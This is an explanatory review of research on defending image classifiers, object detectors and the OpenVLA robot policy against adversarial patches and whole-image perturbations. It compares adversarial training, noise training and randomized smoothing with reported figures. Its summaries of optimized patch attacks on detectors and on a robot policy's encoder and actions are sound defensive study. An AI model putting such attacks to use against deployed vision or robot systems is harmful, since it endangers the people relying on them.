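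Randomized smoothing did better than adversarial training against whole-image changes here, but not against another attack in the same 2019 paper. In that attack, an optimized pattern filled the frame of a pair of glasses in photographs of faces, and the smoothed networks' accuracy fell below 20% even when the attack was fairly weak.

A third test used one optimized patch for many photographs of faces. The training rectangles covered about 10% of the image. After training with the wider of two rectangle shapes, the 2019 network recognized 97.8% of faces when the patch covered 10% of the image, 97.2% at 15%, 81.2% at 20%, and 24.2% at 25%. The training therefore helped against patches somewhat larger than the rectangles, but the protection fell quickly as the patches grew further.

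### Why training on small whole-image changes need not stop a patch

A patch moves some pixels by far more than $\varepsilon$, so the guarantee for small whole-image changes does not cover it.

As a simplified example, suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the absolute values of the weights add up to $W$. Changing every pixel by 8 can shift the output by at most $8W$. A patch that covers 5% of the image and changes each pixel it covers by 160 has the same average change per pixel, since $0.05 \times 160 = 8$. But if those pixels account for 30% of $W$, the patch can shift the output by $160 \times 0.3W = 48W$, six times as much.

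In a linear model like this one, training against whole-image changes in effect penalizes $W$. This penalty tends to favour relying on few pixels, which would make a well-placed patch more effective. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a possible reason the training might sometimes do harm.

Whole-image adversarial training made face recognition less robust to patches in the 2019 experiments by Wu and colleagues. With a patch over 5% of the image, their undefended network recognized 80.7% of faces, while eight networks trained with different versions of the method recognized only between 22% and 57%. Poor accuracy on unaltered faces explains some of these results but not all, since one of the eight scored 97.9% on unaltered faces and 52.5% with the patch.

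The training had worked against the attack it was designed for. In 2019, one of those eight networks kept 73.6% accuracy under whole-image changes of up to 8, which reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero. On traffic signs, the same kind of training also gave some protection against patches, raising accuracy under a 5% patch from 75.9% to 86.9%. Robustness to whole-image changes can therefore help or hurt against a patch, and finding out which requires testing with patches.

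### PBCAT: patches and whole-image changes together

Object detectors are harder to defend than classifiers because they must find and label every object in an image, and each object could carry its own patch. Searching for a patch position on every object would be very slow. *PBCAT*, presented by Li, Zhu and colleagues at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, avoids this search and combines two kinds of perturbation.

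One is a whole-image change of at most 4 on the scale from 0 to 255. The other is a stronger change of up to 64 inside selected parts of each object. With $\delta_g$ for the whole-image change, $\delta_p$ for the patch and $M$ for a mask that selects parts of the patch, the total perturbation is roughly

$$\delta = M \odot \delta_p + \delta_g .$$

The program chooses the selected parts in three stages:

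1. It picks a random position for a square patch, usually near the middle of the object's bounding box. If the patch were always in the same place relative to the box, the detector could learn to read off the box from the patch. For a square box, the patch is 40% as wide as the box.
2. It divides the patch into 64 small squares and computes the average size of the loss gradient in each.
3. It keeps the 32 squares with the largest gradients and leaves the others without the stronger change.

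Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch, so the detector also trains on objects without one. To save time, the program uses one gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the network. It repeats each batch eight times in a row, building up the perturbation gradually. The detector also starts from an image network that was already adversarially trained, which Li and colleagues consider necessary. They did not test the popular YOLO detectors because those had no such starting network available.

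Their main tests use three attacks on person detection. One uses an optimized patch, and the other two cover a simulated person's clothing with either a repeating pattern (AdvTexture) or a camouflage-like one (AdvCaT). They optimized all three afresh against each defended detector, so the attacks are adaptive. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined area. The detector is Faster R-CNN, a widely used convolutional model.

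| Training or defence | Optimized patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Best of ten filters and other add-ons, chosen separately for each attack | 64.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Whole-image changes only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and whole-image changes | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half of the small squares | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
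| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT only slightly lowered the detector's score on ordinary photographs of people, from 96.2 without any defence to 95.4. PBCAT was trained on small patches and faint whole-image changes, neither of which looks like patterned clothing, so the gains against the two clothing attacks are evidence of some transfer to new attacks.

In the 2025 study, training on square patches alone gave no protection, even against a patch. Rectangle training had succeeded in 2019, but with a very different inner maximization. Wu and colleagues searched for the rectangle's position, took 30 or more steps in their best runs and allowed any colour. The 2025 patch-only training used random positions, one gradient step per update and weaker changes. The weaker search could explain the difference in results, although the tasks and networks also differed. Choosing the small squares by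 gradient also worked much better than choosing them at random, especially against AdvTexture.

The results against clothing depend heavily on the settings. Li and colleagues' method scored 50.8 under AdvTexture with 16 squares, but only 20.4 when they treated every pixel as its own square. Doubling the patch's width in the 16-square version roughly halved the score, to 24.6, perhaps because large patches destroy too much of the object. They compared these settings on the same attacks as in their main results, so the method may do less well against attacks that weren't used to choose the settings. Their ablation tables also list PBCAT's score under AdvTexture as 63.3 instead of 60.2, without an explanation.

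Results were less consistent on other detectors. On FCOS, another convolutional detector, training on whole-image changes lowered the score under the optimized patch from 53.9 to 29.9, while PBCAT raised it only to 58.0. On DN-DETR, which uses a transformer (a network that relates all parts of an image to one another), PBCAT raised the score under the patch from 2.4 to 56.3, but the score under AdvTexture was only 16.8. PBCAT had the highest score in all six comparisons on these two detectors. An appendix to *PBCAT* tests patches with Faster R-CNN on all 80 object categories of a standard photograph collection. The average score was 18.4 without a defence, 30.7 after training on whole-image changes and 37.8 with PBCAT.

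Almost all of this evidence comes from digital simulation. Li and colleagues argue that simulation is enough, because printing errors and changing light usually weaken an attack. That is reasonable for the attack itself, but poor light also makes ordinary people harder to detect, so a detector's total accuracy may still be lower in a real room. Their only physical test used four existing videos of people in adversarial clothing. PBCAT found the people in most frames, but the paper gives no detection rate. The clothing's design predates PBCAT, so this was not an adaptive attack.

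### Mixing attacks in training

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, asked which attacks are best to train on. They studied only changes spread over the whole image, not patches or physical objects. One attack, OSFD, distorts the features a detector relies on, so that the detector misses objects or reports false ones. Another, EBAD, makes the detector assign the wrong label.

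The table gives the YOLOv3 detector's mean average precision over object classes after further training on different sets of images. The EBAD column uses the strongest version of that attack.

| Images used for further training | No attack | OSFD | EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

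Training on the mixture protects against each attack almost as well as training on that attack alone. The same happened with Faster R-CNN, so the benefit does not seem to depend on one detector. Mixing in unaltered images was less useful. When only a quarter of the training images contained a third attack, CAA, the detector scored 23.0 under OSFD, compared with 53.0 when all of them did, and it gained only two points on unaltered images.

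However, Winter and colleagues created the attacked images before training and did not repeat the search as the network changed, as the 2017 loop does. They also do not report optimizing the attacks again on the retrained detectors. Their results are therefore good evidence about known attacks, but weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts to the defence.

The 2026 benchmark also measured whether attacks optimized on one detector work on another. Winter and colleagues conclude that the attacks transfer poorly from convolutional detectors to modern transformer-based ones. Their measurements support this only for one detector, DINO, which lost 27.3% of its score under OSFD images made for YOLOv3. DETR, which combines a transformer with a convolutional image network, lost 89.5%, and Mask R-CNN, run with a transformer as its image network, lost 85.5%.

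DINO also had the highest clean performance and a larger image network than Mask R-CNN, so the transformer may not explain its resistance. When Winter and colleagues made the OSFD images on Mask R-CNN, which has an image network from the same family as DINO's, DINO's loss rose to 40.2%. They never optimized an attack directly on DINO. The undefended DN-DETR in the 2025 tests scored only 2.4 under a patch optimized against it, which suggests that a transformer-based detector can be very fragile when the attacker has access to it.

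### Measured robustness and proof

Testing a network against one attack gives only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack may find errors that the first one missed. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It classified 93.2% of digits correctly under a 40-step attack, but 89.3% under an attack with 100 steps and 20 random starts.

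Certified defences prove that no perturbation within a stated limit can cause a particular kind of error. Li and colleagues dismissed them for detectors in 2025 because they cover only very small perturbations and run slowly. Winter and colleagues list two methods with proofs against patches, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, but these work by scanning or masking parts of the image. Adversarial training as described here comes with no such proof. It can make a network much more robust to attacks that the training program can simulate, but this robustness is only ever measured against attacks that someone has tried.

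## Why random sampling rarely finds an optimized patch

Filling a patch with random colours takes almost no computation, whereas the inner maximization needs extra gradient computations for every update. The chance that a long run of random patches includes harmful ones depends mainly on how many values the attacker can set independently.

### A patch with 7,500 values

A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 values. Suppose a network multiplies each value by a weight of 0.01 and adds the results to get a score. The robot makes the wrong movement if a patch lowers the score by 5, which is the decision margin. Each value starts at mid-grey, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the patch moves it up or down by 0.5.

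Changing one value then shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. An optimizer moves all 7,500 values in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by 7,500 × 0.005 = 37.5, or 7.5 times the margin.

A random patch tosses a coin for each value, so most of the shifts cancel. The variances of independent shifts add up, which gives the total a standard deviation of

$$0.005 \times \sqrt{7500} \approx 0.43 .$$

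To cross the margin, at least 4,250 of the 7,500 values must move in the harmful direction. If coin tosses decide each direction, 3,750 values do so on average, with a standard deviation of 43, so the margin is more than 11 standard deviations away. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, the chance of reaching 4,250 is below 1 in $10^{28}$. The optimizer can move 43% of the values in the wrong direction and still succeed.

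For weights $w_i$ and changes of $\pm a$, the worst shift is $a\sum_i |w_i|$ and the standard deviation of a random shift is $a\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. With $n$ values, their ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}} \;\le\; \sqrt{n} .$$

The two sides are equal when all the weights have the same size, as they do here, so the ratio is $\sqrt{7500} \approx 87$. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio is about 69. If only one weight is nonzero, the ratio is 1, and choosing the sign of that value at random gives the worst patch half the time.

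*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the numerator of this ratio to explain why tiny changes can fool a network. The worst shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even when the size of the change to each input stays the same.

The same ratio appears in real networks, even though they don't compute a weighted sum. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, a perturbation in a random direction must be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest harmful one to be harmful itself. Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, and a perturbation's length is the square root of the sum of its squared changes.

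Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can optimize only over combinations of $m$ random patterns. This attacker needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one, or 10 times as long when $m$ is 1% of $d$. In 2016 they tested this formula on four image classifiers, with $m$ as low as 1% of $d$, and the average results were within 10% of it. Optimizing over even a small set of random patterns is therefore far more effective than sampling many of them. In the patch example, an optimized combination of about 130 random patterns is enough to cross the margin with a perturbation as long as the worst patch, if individual values may leave the normal colour range.

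### What each kind of training penalizes

Random noise does change what a network learns. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding a little noise to the inputs has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss. The noise must average zero and be independent from one input to the next. If its variance is $\eta^2$ and the loss is half the squared error, the penalty is $\eta^2/2$ times the sum of the squared derivatives of the output. In a linear model those derivatives are the weights, so training minimizes

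$$L + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2 .$$

Adversarial training penalizes something else. Take a linear classifier with the two labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, whose margin on an image $x$ is $y(w \cdot x + b)$. Goodfellow and colleagues derived in 2014 that if each input can change by up to $\varepsilon$, training on the worst case replaces this margin with

$$y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

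In the patch example, the margin of 5 becomes 5 − 37.5 = −32.5, so the loss is large until training reduces the weights or raises the original margin. Once the original margin is well above the subtracted term, the loss is near zero and has little further effect on the weights.

The two penalties favour different networks. The absolute weights add up to 75 both in the network with 7,500 weights of 0.01 and in one with 75 weights of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the worst patch shifts both scores by 37.5. The squared weights add up to 0.75 in the first network and 75 in the second. Training with noise therefore strongly favours the first network, which spreads its weight thinly over many pixels, although an optimized patch can do as much damage to it as to the second.

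Strong enough noise would eventually push all the weights inside a patch towards zero, as long as the rest of the image was enough for the task. That could protect against a patch that always covers the same corner of the image, but if the patch can be anywhere, the network would have to ignore the whole image.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with random changes to every pixel. They then attacked the networks with optimized changes of the same maximum size, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

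| Training | Error under the optimized attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 |
| Each pixel moved up or down by 0.25 at random | 86.2 |
| Each pixel moved by a random amount up to 0.25 | 90.4 |
| Adversarial | 17.9 |

Both the attack and the adversarial training used a single gradient step. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues showed that such training can fail badly against a multi-step attack, so 17.9% probably understates the error under a better attack. The results for training with noise don't have this problem, because even the weak attack defeated it.

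### A lamp with six settings

An attacker with a lamp has far fewer choices. The spotlight that Watanabe and colleagues describe has six settings, such as its hue and beam width. Suppose half of each setting's range is harmful, and the robot fails only when all six settings are in their harmful halves. The chance of this in a uniform random draw is $(1/2)^6 = 1/64$, and the chance of at least one harmful scene in $N$ draws is

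$$1 - \left(\frac{63}{64}\right)^N ,$$

which reaches 99% at $N = 293$. A domain randomization program renders that many scenes almost immediately.

Six settings don't guarantee this, however. If only a tenth of each setting's range is harmful, one scene in a million is harmful, and a 99% chance of finding one takes about 4.6 million draws. Drawing one harmful scene also doesn't ensure that the model learns to handle it. Even in the easy case, harmful scenes make up only 1.6% of the training data, so they get only 1.6% of the weight in the average loss.

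### How far robustness to noise carries over

Random variation has a better case than the patch example suggests, because errors under noise and errors under small optimized changes are connected. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from a flat boundary. Suppose a network misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the copies of an image with Gaussian noise (noise that follows a bell curve) of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each value. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

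$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu) ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

For noise of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a distance of 0.23 from the original photograph to the nearest error. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, is 5.54 from the original, about 24 times as far. In 2019, Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several real networks and found most of them at about the predicted distance.

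If the formula holds, a network that makes fewer errors under noise should also be harder to fool. Ford and colleagues found in 2019 that training on noise moderately improved robustness to small optimized changes, and that adversarial training improved it more. This result need not conflict with the MNIST experiment, because the optimized changes there were as large as the noise. On CIFAR10, the distances that Ford and colleagues measured went up to 1, while the training noise was typically several times larger. Training on noise can therefore protect against optimized changes that are much smaller than the noise.

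This protection is hard to increase much. Cutting the error rate under noise from 1% to 0.01% moves the nearest error only from $2.3\sigma$ to $3.7\sigma$ away. Lowering the error rate is itself hard. A CIFAR10 network trained in 2019 with noise of 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images, but only 77.5% of noisy images it had not seen.

Noise is also a useful test of a defence because it takes little compute. In 2019, Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy under noise. But a robust network can also fail this test. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained in 2017 resisted small optimized changes but was no better under noise.

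### Randomized smoothing and its radius

Randomized smoothing, which takes a base network's most common answer over many noisy copies of an image, comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this most common answer can't change under any perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big) .$$

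Here $p_A$ is the probability that the base network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up. A perturbation shifts every noisy copy, and some may cross into another class. Cohen and colleagues asked which base network would lose the most copies, given $p_A$ and $p_B$. With two classes, the worst case is a network with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, and the formula gives the distance at which that network's answer changes. Every other base network with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ is at least as safe, so the guarantee needs no assumption about how the network works. They also proved that $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone can't justify a larger radius.

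With noise of 0.5, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the certified radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16. The patch that changes 7,500 colour values by 0.5 each has length $0.5 \times \sqrt{7500} \approx 43$, which is 37 times the radius. A radius of 1.16 covers changes of 0.5 in only five colour values, fewer than two pixels' worth.

Taking more samples barely increases the certified radius. Even if the base network gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius certifiable with 99.9% confidence is about $4\sigma$, or 2 in this example. Stronger noise increases the radius but obscures the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues in 2019 certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean performance of 67%, and 12% at a radius of 3, with a clean performance of 44%. Each certificate took 110 seconds, compared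 with 0.15 seconds for an uncertified prediction from 100 noisy copies.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that extended the method, either by adding adversarial training to increase the radii or by certifying regions of different shapes. It also lists several negative results about smoothing.

A patch outside the certified radius doesn't necessarily succeed, as the partial protection against stickers in Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik's 2019 stop-sign tests showed.

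### When pixels change together

The chance of 1 in $10^{28}$ applies only if a program draws every value independently. All the weights in the example are positive, so the worst patch is black. If a program drew one random shade of grey for the whole patch, 43% of its patches would cross the margin. If it divided the patch into 100 square tiles and made each one black or white at random, about 10% would. The chance of crossing the margin therefore depends more on the number of independent choices than on the number of pixels.

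Plain patches work so well here only because neighbouring weights have the same sign. If the signs alternated from pixel to pixel, a grey or black patch would not change the score. Real networks are between these two cases, and they respond strongly to some regular patterns.

In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018) added faint patterns from computer graphics to whole ImageNet photographs. Four parameters control each type of pattern, and the researchers drew their values at random. The patterns fooled networks far more often than independent pixel noise did. When the researchers could choose among the random patterns separately for each photograph, they fooled each of five networks on more than 72% of the images. One of the five had undergone a form of adversarial training. The patterns covered the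 whole image, so these figures don't apply to a small patch, but the results show that random sampling can find harmful changes when a few parameters control all the pixels.

Domain randomization already uses patterns of this kind, such as the gradients and checkers of Tobin and colleagues, but training on the right random patterns may not be enough. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average mix of coarse and fine detail as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They also found that both noise training and adversarial training made networks much less sensitive to fine patterns but slightly more sensitive to the coarsest ones.

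*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly in the direction of a one-step attack than in random directions, and rejects Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation for that reason. This is a serious objection to linearity as the cause of adversarial examples. It matters less for the comparison between random and optimized changes, because Fawzi and colleagues' 2016 argument requires only a nearly flat boundary between classes, and they measured ordinary non-linear networks.

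## Random and optimized patches compared in experiments

The most direct way to test whether training on random patches protects against optimized ones is to train copies of a network on each kind, then optimize new patches against every copy. Rao, Stutz and Schiele did this with image classifiers in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020). No published robot study appears to have done the same, so the evidence on robots comes from experiments that make only part of the comparison.

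### Image classifiers trained on both kinds of patch

Rao and colleagues used CIFAR10 photographs and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Each image measured 32 by 32 pixels and each patch 8 by 8, about 6% of the image. This gives an attacker 192 colour values to choose. The patch had to stay outside the central 10 by 10 pixels so that it couldn't simply cover the object.

All the networks had the same architecture and were trained from scratch. One was trained on images without patches, and another on images with randomly coloured patches at random positions. For the others, the training program added patches to half the images in each batch, optimizing each patch for its image with 25 gradient steps against the current network. These adversarially trained networks differed only in the patch's position, which was fixed, random or chosen by a search.

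The search starts at a random position and adjusts position and colours together. After each gradient step on the colours, the program tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and measures the loss for each shift. It keeps the shift that raises the loss most, or leaves the patch in place if none raises it. A version that needs less computation tries one random direction per step. Both versions can get stuck at a position that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so the attacks in the test started from many different positions.

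For the test, Rao and colleagues attacked each image 33 times, using 100 gradient steps in 30 attempts and 1,000 in the other three. An image counted as an error if the network misclassified it without a patch or in any of the attempts. The attacks were adaptive because they used the gradients of the network under test. The table gives the percentage of images each network got wrong in the 2020 test, with the attack searching in all four directions.

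| Patches used in training | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, attack | Traffic signs, no attack | Traffic signs, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 100.0 | 2.7 | 98.8 |
| Random colours, random position | 9.1 | 99.9 | 2.0 | 79.9 |
| Optimized colours, fixed position | 10.1 | 85.1 | 2.1 | 93.9 |
| Optimized colours, random position | 9.1 | 63.3 | 2.1 | 16.4 |
| Optimized colours, searched position | 8.8 | 45.1 | 2.7 | 10.6 |

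Training on random patches barely helped on photographs. On traffic signs it lowered the error in 2020 by 19 points, but the best adversarially trained networks made about an eighth as many errors. Adversarial training still left many errors on photographs, where the best network in the table failed on almost half of the images.

The traffic sign results also separate the effect of colour from the effect of position. In 2020, the network trained on optimized patches in a fixed position had an error rate of 3.0% when the attack used the same position. When the attack could move the patch, the error rate rose to 93.9%, which was worse than that of the network trained on random colours at random positions. Training with optimized colours at random positions reduced it to 16.4%. Random variation was therefore useful for the patch's position, which has few possible values, but was a poor substitute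 for optimizing its colours.

Searching for the position helped further, though not consistently. The full search evaluates the network five times per step, so Rao and colleagues also compared the methods at 50 evaluations per training patch. On photographs, random positions with 50 colour steps gave 35.7% errors in 2020, less than any network in the table, while the full search with ten steps gave 56.5%. On traffic signs, the search with fewer evaluations per step did best, with 10.4% errors against 20.0% for random positions. The tables don't show how much results varied between repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

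None of the training methods noticeably harmed performance on clean images in Rao and colleagues' 2020 experiments. They suggest that patched images are so unlike ordinary ones that learning to handle them does not interfere with performance on ordinary images. That can't be true in general, because training against larger rectangles lowered the accuracy of Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik's network on traffic signs by six points in 2019.

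Each of these patches was made for a single image. In 2020, Rao and colleagues also ran one test with universal patches, which are made to work across many images, and aimed to make the network choose a particular class. The error was 74.8% after ordinary training. After adversarial training with the full search it was 9.1%, which is close to the error without any patch. They did not report the error for the network trained on random patches. Universal patches are harder for an attacker to make, so that network's error against them might be lower than the 99.9% in the table.

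### Short attacks and long attacks

The same experiment with a weaker attack would have supported a different conclusion. The next table gives the error on photographs in 2020 under attacks of different lengths. Each attack made three attempts per image and did not search for the patch position.

| Patches used in training | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
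| None | 96.9 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Random colours, random position | 54.7 | 76.1 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 97.5 |
| Optimized colours, random position | 16.4 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 37.9 | 57.2 |

After 10 steps of searching for a harmful patch, training on random patches seems to have cut the error almost in half compared with ordinary training. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.5 points. Training on random patches made harmful patches harder to find, but almost every image still had one.

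More attempts have a similar effect to more steps. In a 2020 experiment with 100 steps, increasing the number of attempts from 3 to 30 raised the randomly trained network's error from 93.8% to 99.4% and the adversarially trained network's error from 18.1% to 33.0%.

The adversarially trained network was trained on patches optimized for 25 steps, and its error held steady against patches optimized for up to 100. Beyond that, its error tripled and was still rising at the end of the table, so the best network's 45.1% error in the first table should be treated as a minimum. Adversarial training clearly outperforms training on random patches at every number of steps in the table, but the size of the advantage depends on how much computation the attacker uses.

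### Infrared detectors that resisted optimized patches

The best evidence in favour of random patches comes from thermal cameras. Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, trained a YOLOv5 detector to find people in infrared images that had random squares pasted onto them. The squares varied in number, size, angle and position. Each was black, filled with noise, or filled with the inverted brightness of the area it covered. In the full version of the method, the detector also learned to report patches as a separate class.

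For comparison, they trained the same detector on optimized patches, with and without the extra class. The table gives the 2023 average precision for detecting people, on a scale from 0 to 100. The textured patch is an optimized pattern with fine detail, which nobody could build for a thermal camera. The heat-pad patch imitates warming and cooling pads that a person could wear.

| Training | No patch | Noise patch | Textured patch | Heat-pad patch |
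|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0 | 64.4 | 20.7 | 36.2 |
| Random patches | 91.9 | 84.1 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Random patches, with patch class | 93.6 | 80.8 | 79.0 | 76.4 |
| Optimized patches | 92.6 | 87.4 | 81.3 | 78.8 |
| Optimized patches, with patch class | 94.0 | 81.6 | 76.4 | 74.3 |

In 2023 experiments with the patch class, training on random patches worked as well as training on optimized ones. Against another attack, which chose the shape and position of the patch separately for each image, both kinds of training raised the score from 50.1 to more than 90. These large gains seem to contradict the classifier results.

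Part of the contradiction disappears when the patch class is removed. Training with random patches then scored 50.9 under the textured patch, while training with optimized patches scored 81.3. This is the closest match to the 2020 comparison of classifiers, and both results favour optimized patches. Much of the full method's success comes from teaching the detector to recognize patches, which is a different defence from learning to detect people despite random occlusions.

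The adversarial training in this comparison was also weak. Strack and colleagues made a new optimized patch only once every 15 epochs, starting at the fifth, so a 50-epoch run used three or four. Rao and colleagues optimized a new patch for every image they altered. Strack and colleagues think their adversarially trained detector overfitted when it also had to locate the patches, because the patches lacked variety.

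Variety mattered for the random patches too. When trained with the patch class but only black squares, the 2023 detector scored 41.1 under the textured patch, compared with 77.5 for noise alone and 78.0 for inverted squares alone. Training on plain black squares teaches a detector to cope with missing information, but not with a misleading texture.

Strack and colleagues do not say whether they optimized the patches again on each defended detector, so it is unclear whether these attacks were adaptive. If they reused patches made for the ordinary detector, those patches were never optimized to avoid being detected as the new patch class. An attacker who knew about that class would look for a patch that hides the person without being recognized as a patch.

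The attacker also had much less freedom than in colour photographs, at least with patches that someone could build. The heat-pad patch consists of nine squares, each warm or cold, which allows at most $2^9 = 512$ patterns. The attack on shape and position likewise used only two values and favoured large connected areas. With so few options, an optimizer has little advantage over random choice. After training on random patches with the patch class, the heat-pad patch lowered the 2023 score only 4.4 points further than plain noise did, so most of the remaining loss probably came from covering part of the person.

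The textured patch had many independent values, so limited freedom can't explain its result. That result depends on whether the attack was adaptive, and it comes from a test set of only 84 images showing 154 people, although Strack and colleagues repeated each experiment five times. The study is good evidence that training on random patches, which takes little compute, can stop crude physical attacks on a thermal camera. It is much weaker evidence that such training can stop a full-colour patch optimized against the defended model.

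### New patches after training on old ones

A more recent experiment shows how much it can matter whether attacks are adaptive. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) developed a faster way to produce many different patches and used 50 of them to train a YOLOv5 object detector. They measured attack success as the share of objects the detector missed.

Before this training, the detector missed 62.1% of objects when the images contained optimized patches. Afterwards it missed 16.2% with the patches from training, but 58.8% with patches optimized against the retrained detector, nearly as many as before.

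This does not mean that adversarial training fails in general, because Lee and colleagues prepared their patches before training, whereas the standard loop searches for new ones as the network changes. A detector trained on a fixed collection of patches can learn to recognize those patches. In 2020, Rao and colleagues generated patches throughout training, and their networks were much more robust to new attacks than undefended ones.

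The exact figures from Lee and colleagues warrant caution. The trained detector reached a mean average precision of 75.5 on images with known patches, but only 46.8 on images without a patch. A patch should not make detection so much easier, so the two tests probably used different images. Before any training on patches, the detector missed 52.5% of objects when the patch contained only random noise. Most of the misses in the original attack therefore didn't depend on optimization.

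In a small adaptive test in the same paper, Lee and colleagues trained another detector with random changes in brightness, geometric distortions, and deleted pixels replaced by noise, then optimized patches against it. Although this augmentation was meant to help with occlusions, the detector still missed 59.3% of objects, compared with 60.0% for one trained without it. The augmentation only loosely resembles training with random patches, because the deleted pixels need not form a connected region.

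Training on the 50 optimized patches lowered the share of objects missed under random noise from 52.5% to 17.8%. Training on optimized patches may therefore protect against random ones even when it does not protect against new optimized ones. The same happened in the main experiment with a robot policy.

### A robot policy fine-tuned on optimized patches

In their 2025 experiments, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA's visual encoder to resist patches and left the large backbone unchanged. They trained the encoder to produce nearly the same vectors for an image with a patch as the original encoder produced for that image without it, and to keep its vectors for unaltered images the same. The two aims had equal weight.

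The patch also changes during this training. The program repeatedly adjusts it to disturb the encoder, trains the encoder on every intermediate version, and restarts the patch from random noise every 1,000 updates. The restarts keep the encoder from adapting to one particular patch.

The test covered the four LIBERO suites, with 50 runs of each task, repeated three times, and used three kinds of optimized patch. Xu and colleagues' encoder attack pushes the encoder's vectors away from their normal values and disturbs their relation to the words of the instruction. The other two attacks come from Wang and colleagues (2024). The action attack pushes the predicted action as far as possible from the correct one, and the position attack does this only for the three components that move the gripper. Each cell gives the percentage of failed attempts before and after fine-tuning.

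| Suite | No patch | Random patch | Encoder attack | Action attack | Position attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 → 17.9 | 34.8 → 19.4 | 100.0 → 39.4 | 98.9 → 65.4 | 99.1 → 46.6 |
| Object | 12.0 → 17.3 | 39.2 → 16.0 | 100.0 → 58.6 | 92.5 → 58.8 | 92.1 → 43.9 |
| Goal | 26.9 → 22.8 | 37.9 → 23.0 | 100.0 → 73.9 | 98.6 → 91.6 | 98.9 → 68.3 |
| Long | 48.1 → 49.0 | 74.9 → 50.2 | 100.0 → 91.2 | 99.6 → 97.4 | 99.6 → 86.7 |
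| Average | 25.3 → 26.8 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 100.0 → 65.8 | 97.4 → 78.3 | 97.4 → 61.4 |

Before fine-tuning, a patch of random noise raised the average failure rate by about 21 percentage points. The encoder attack raised it by 75 percentage points, to 100%. The patches were the same size, so the difference comes from their content.

Noise and optimized patches also had different effects inside the network. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly OpenVLA links each word of the instruction to each part of the image. These links stayed largely the same with a noise patch in the corner. With an optimized patch, they concentrated on the patch and weakened for the robot arm and task objects.

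Fine-tuning removed nearly all the harm from random patches. Afterwards, the failure rate was only 0.4 points higher with a random patch than with no patch. The table shows that the average fell by 19.6 points, although the paper's text gives 21.5.

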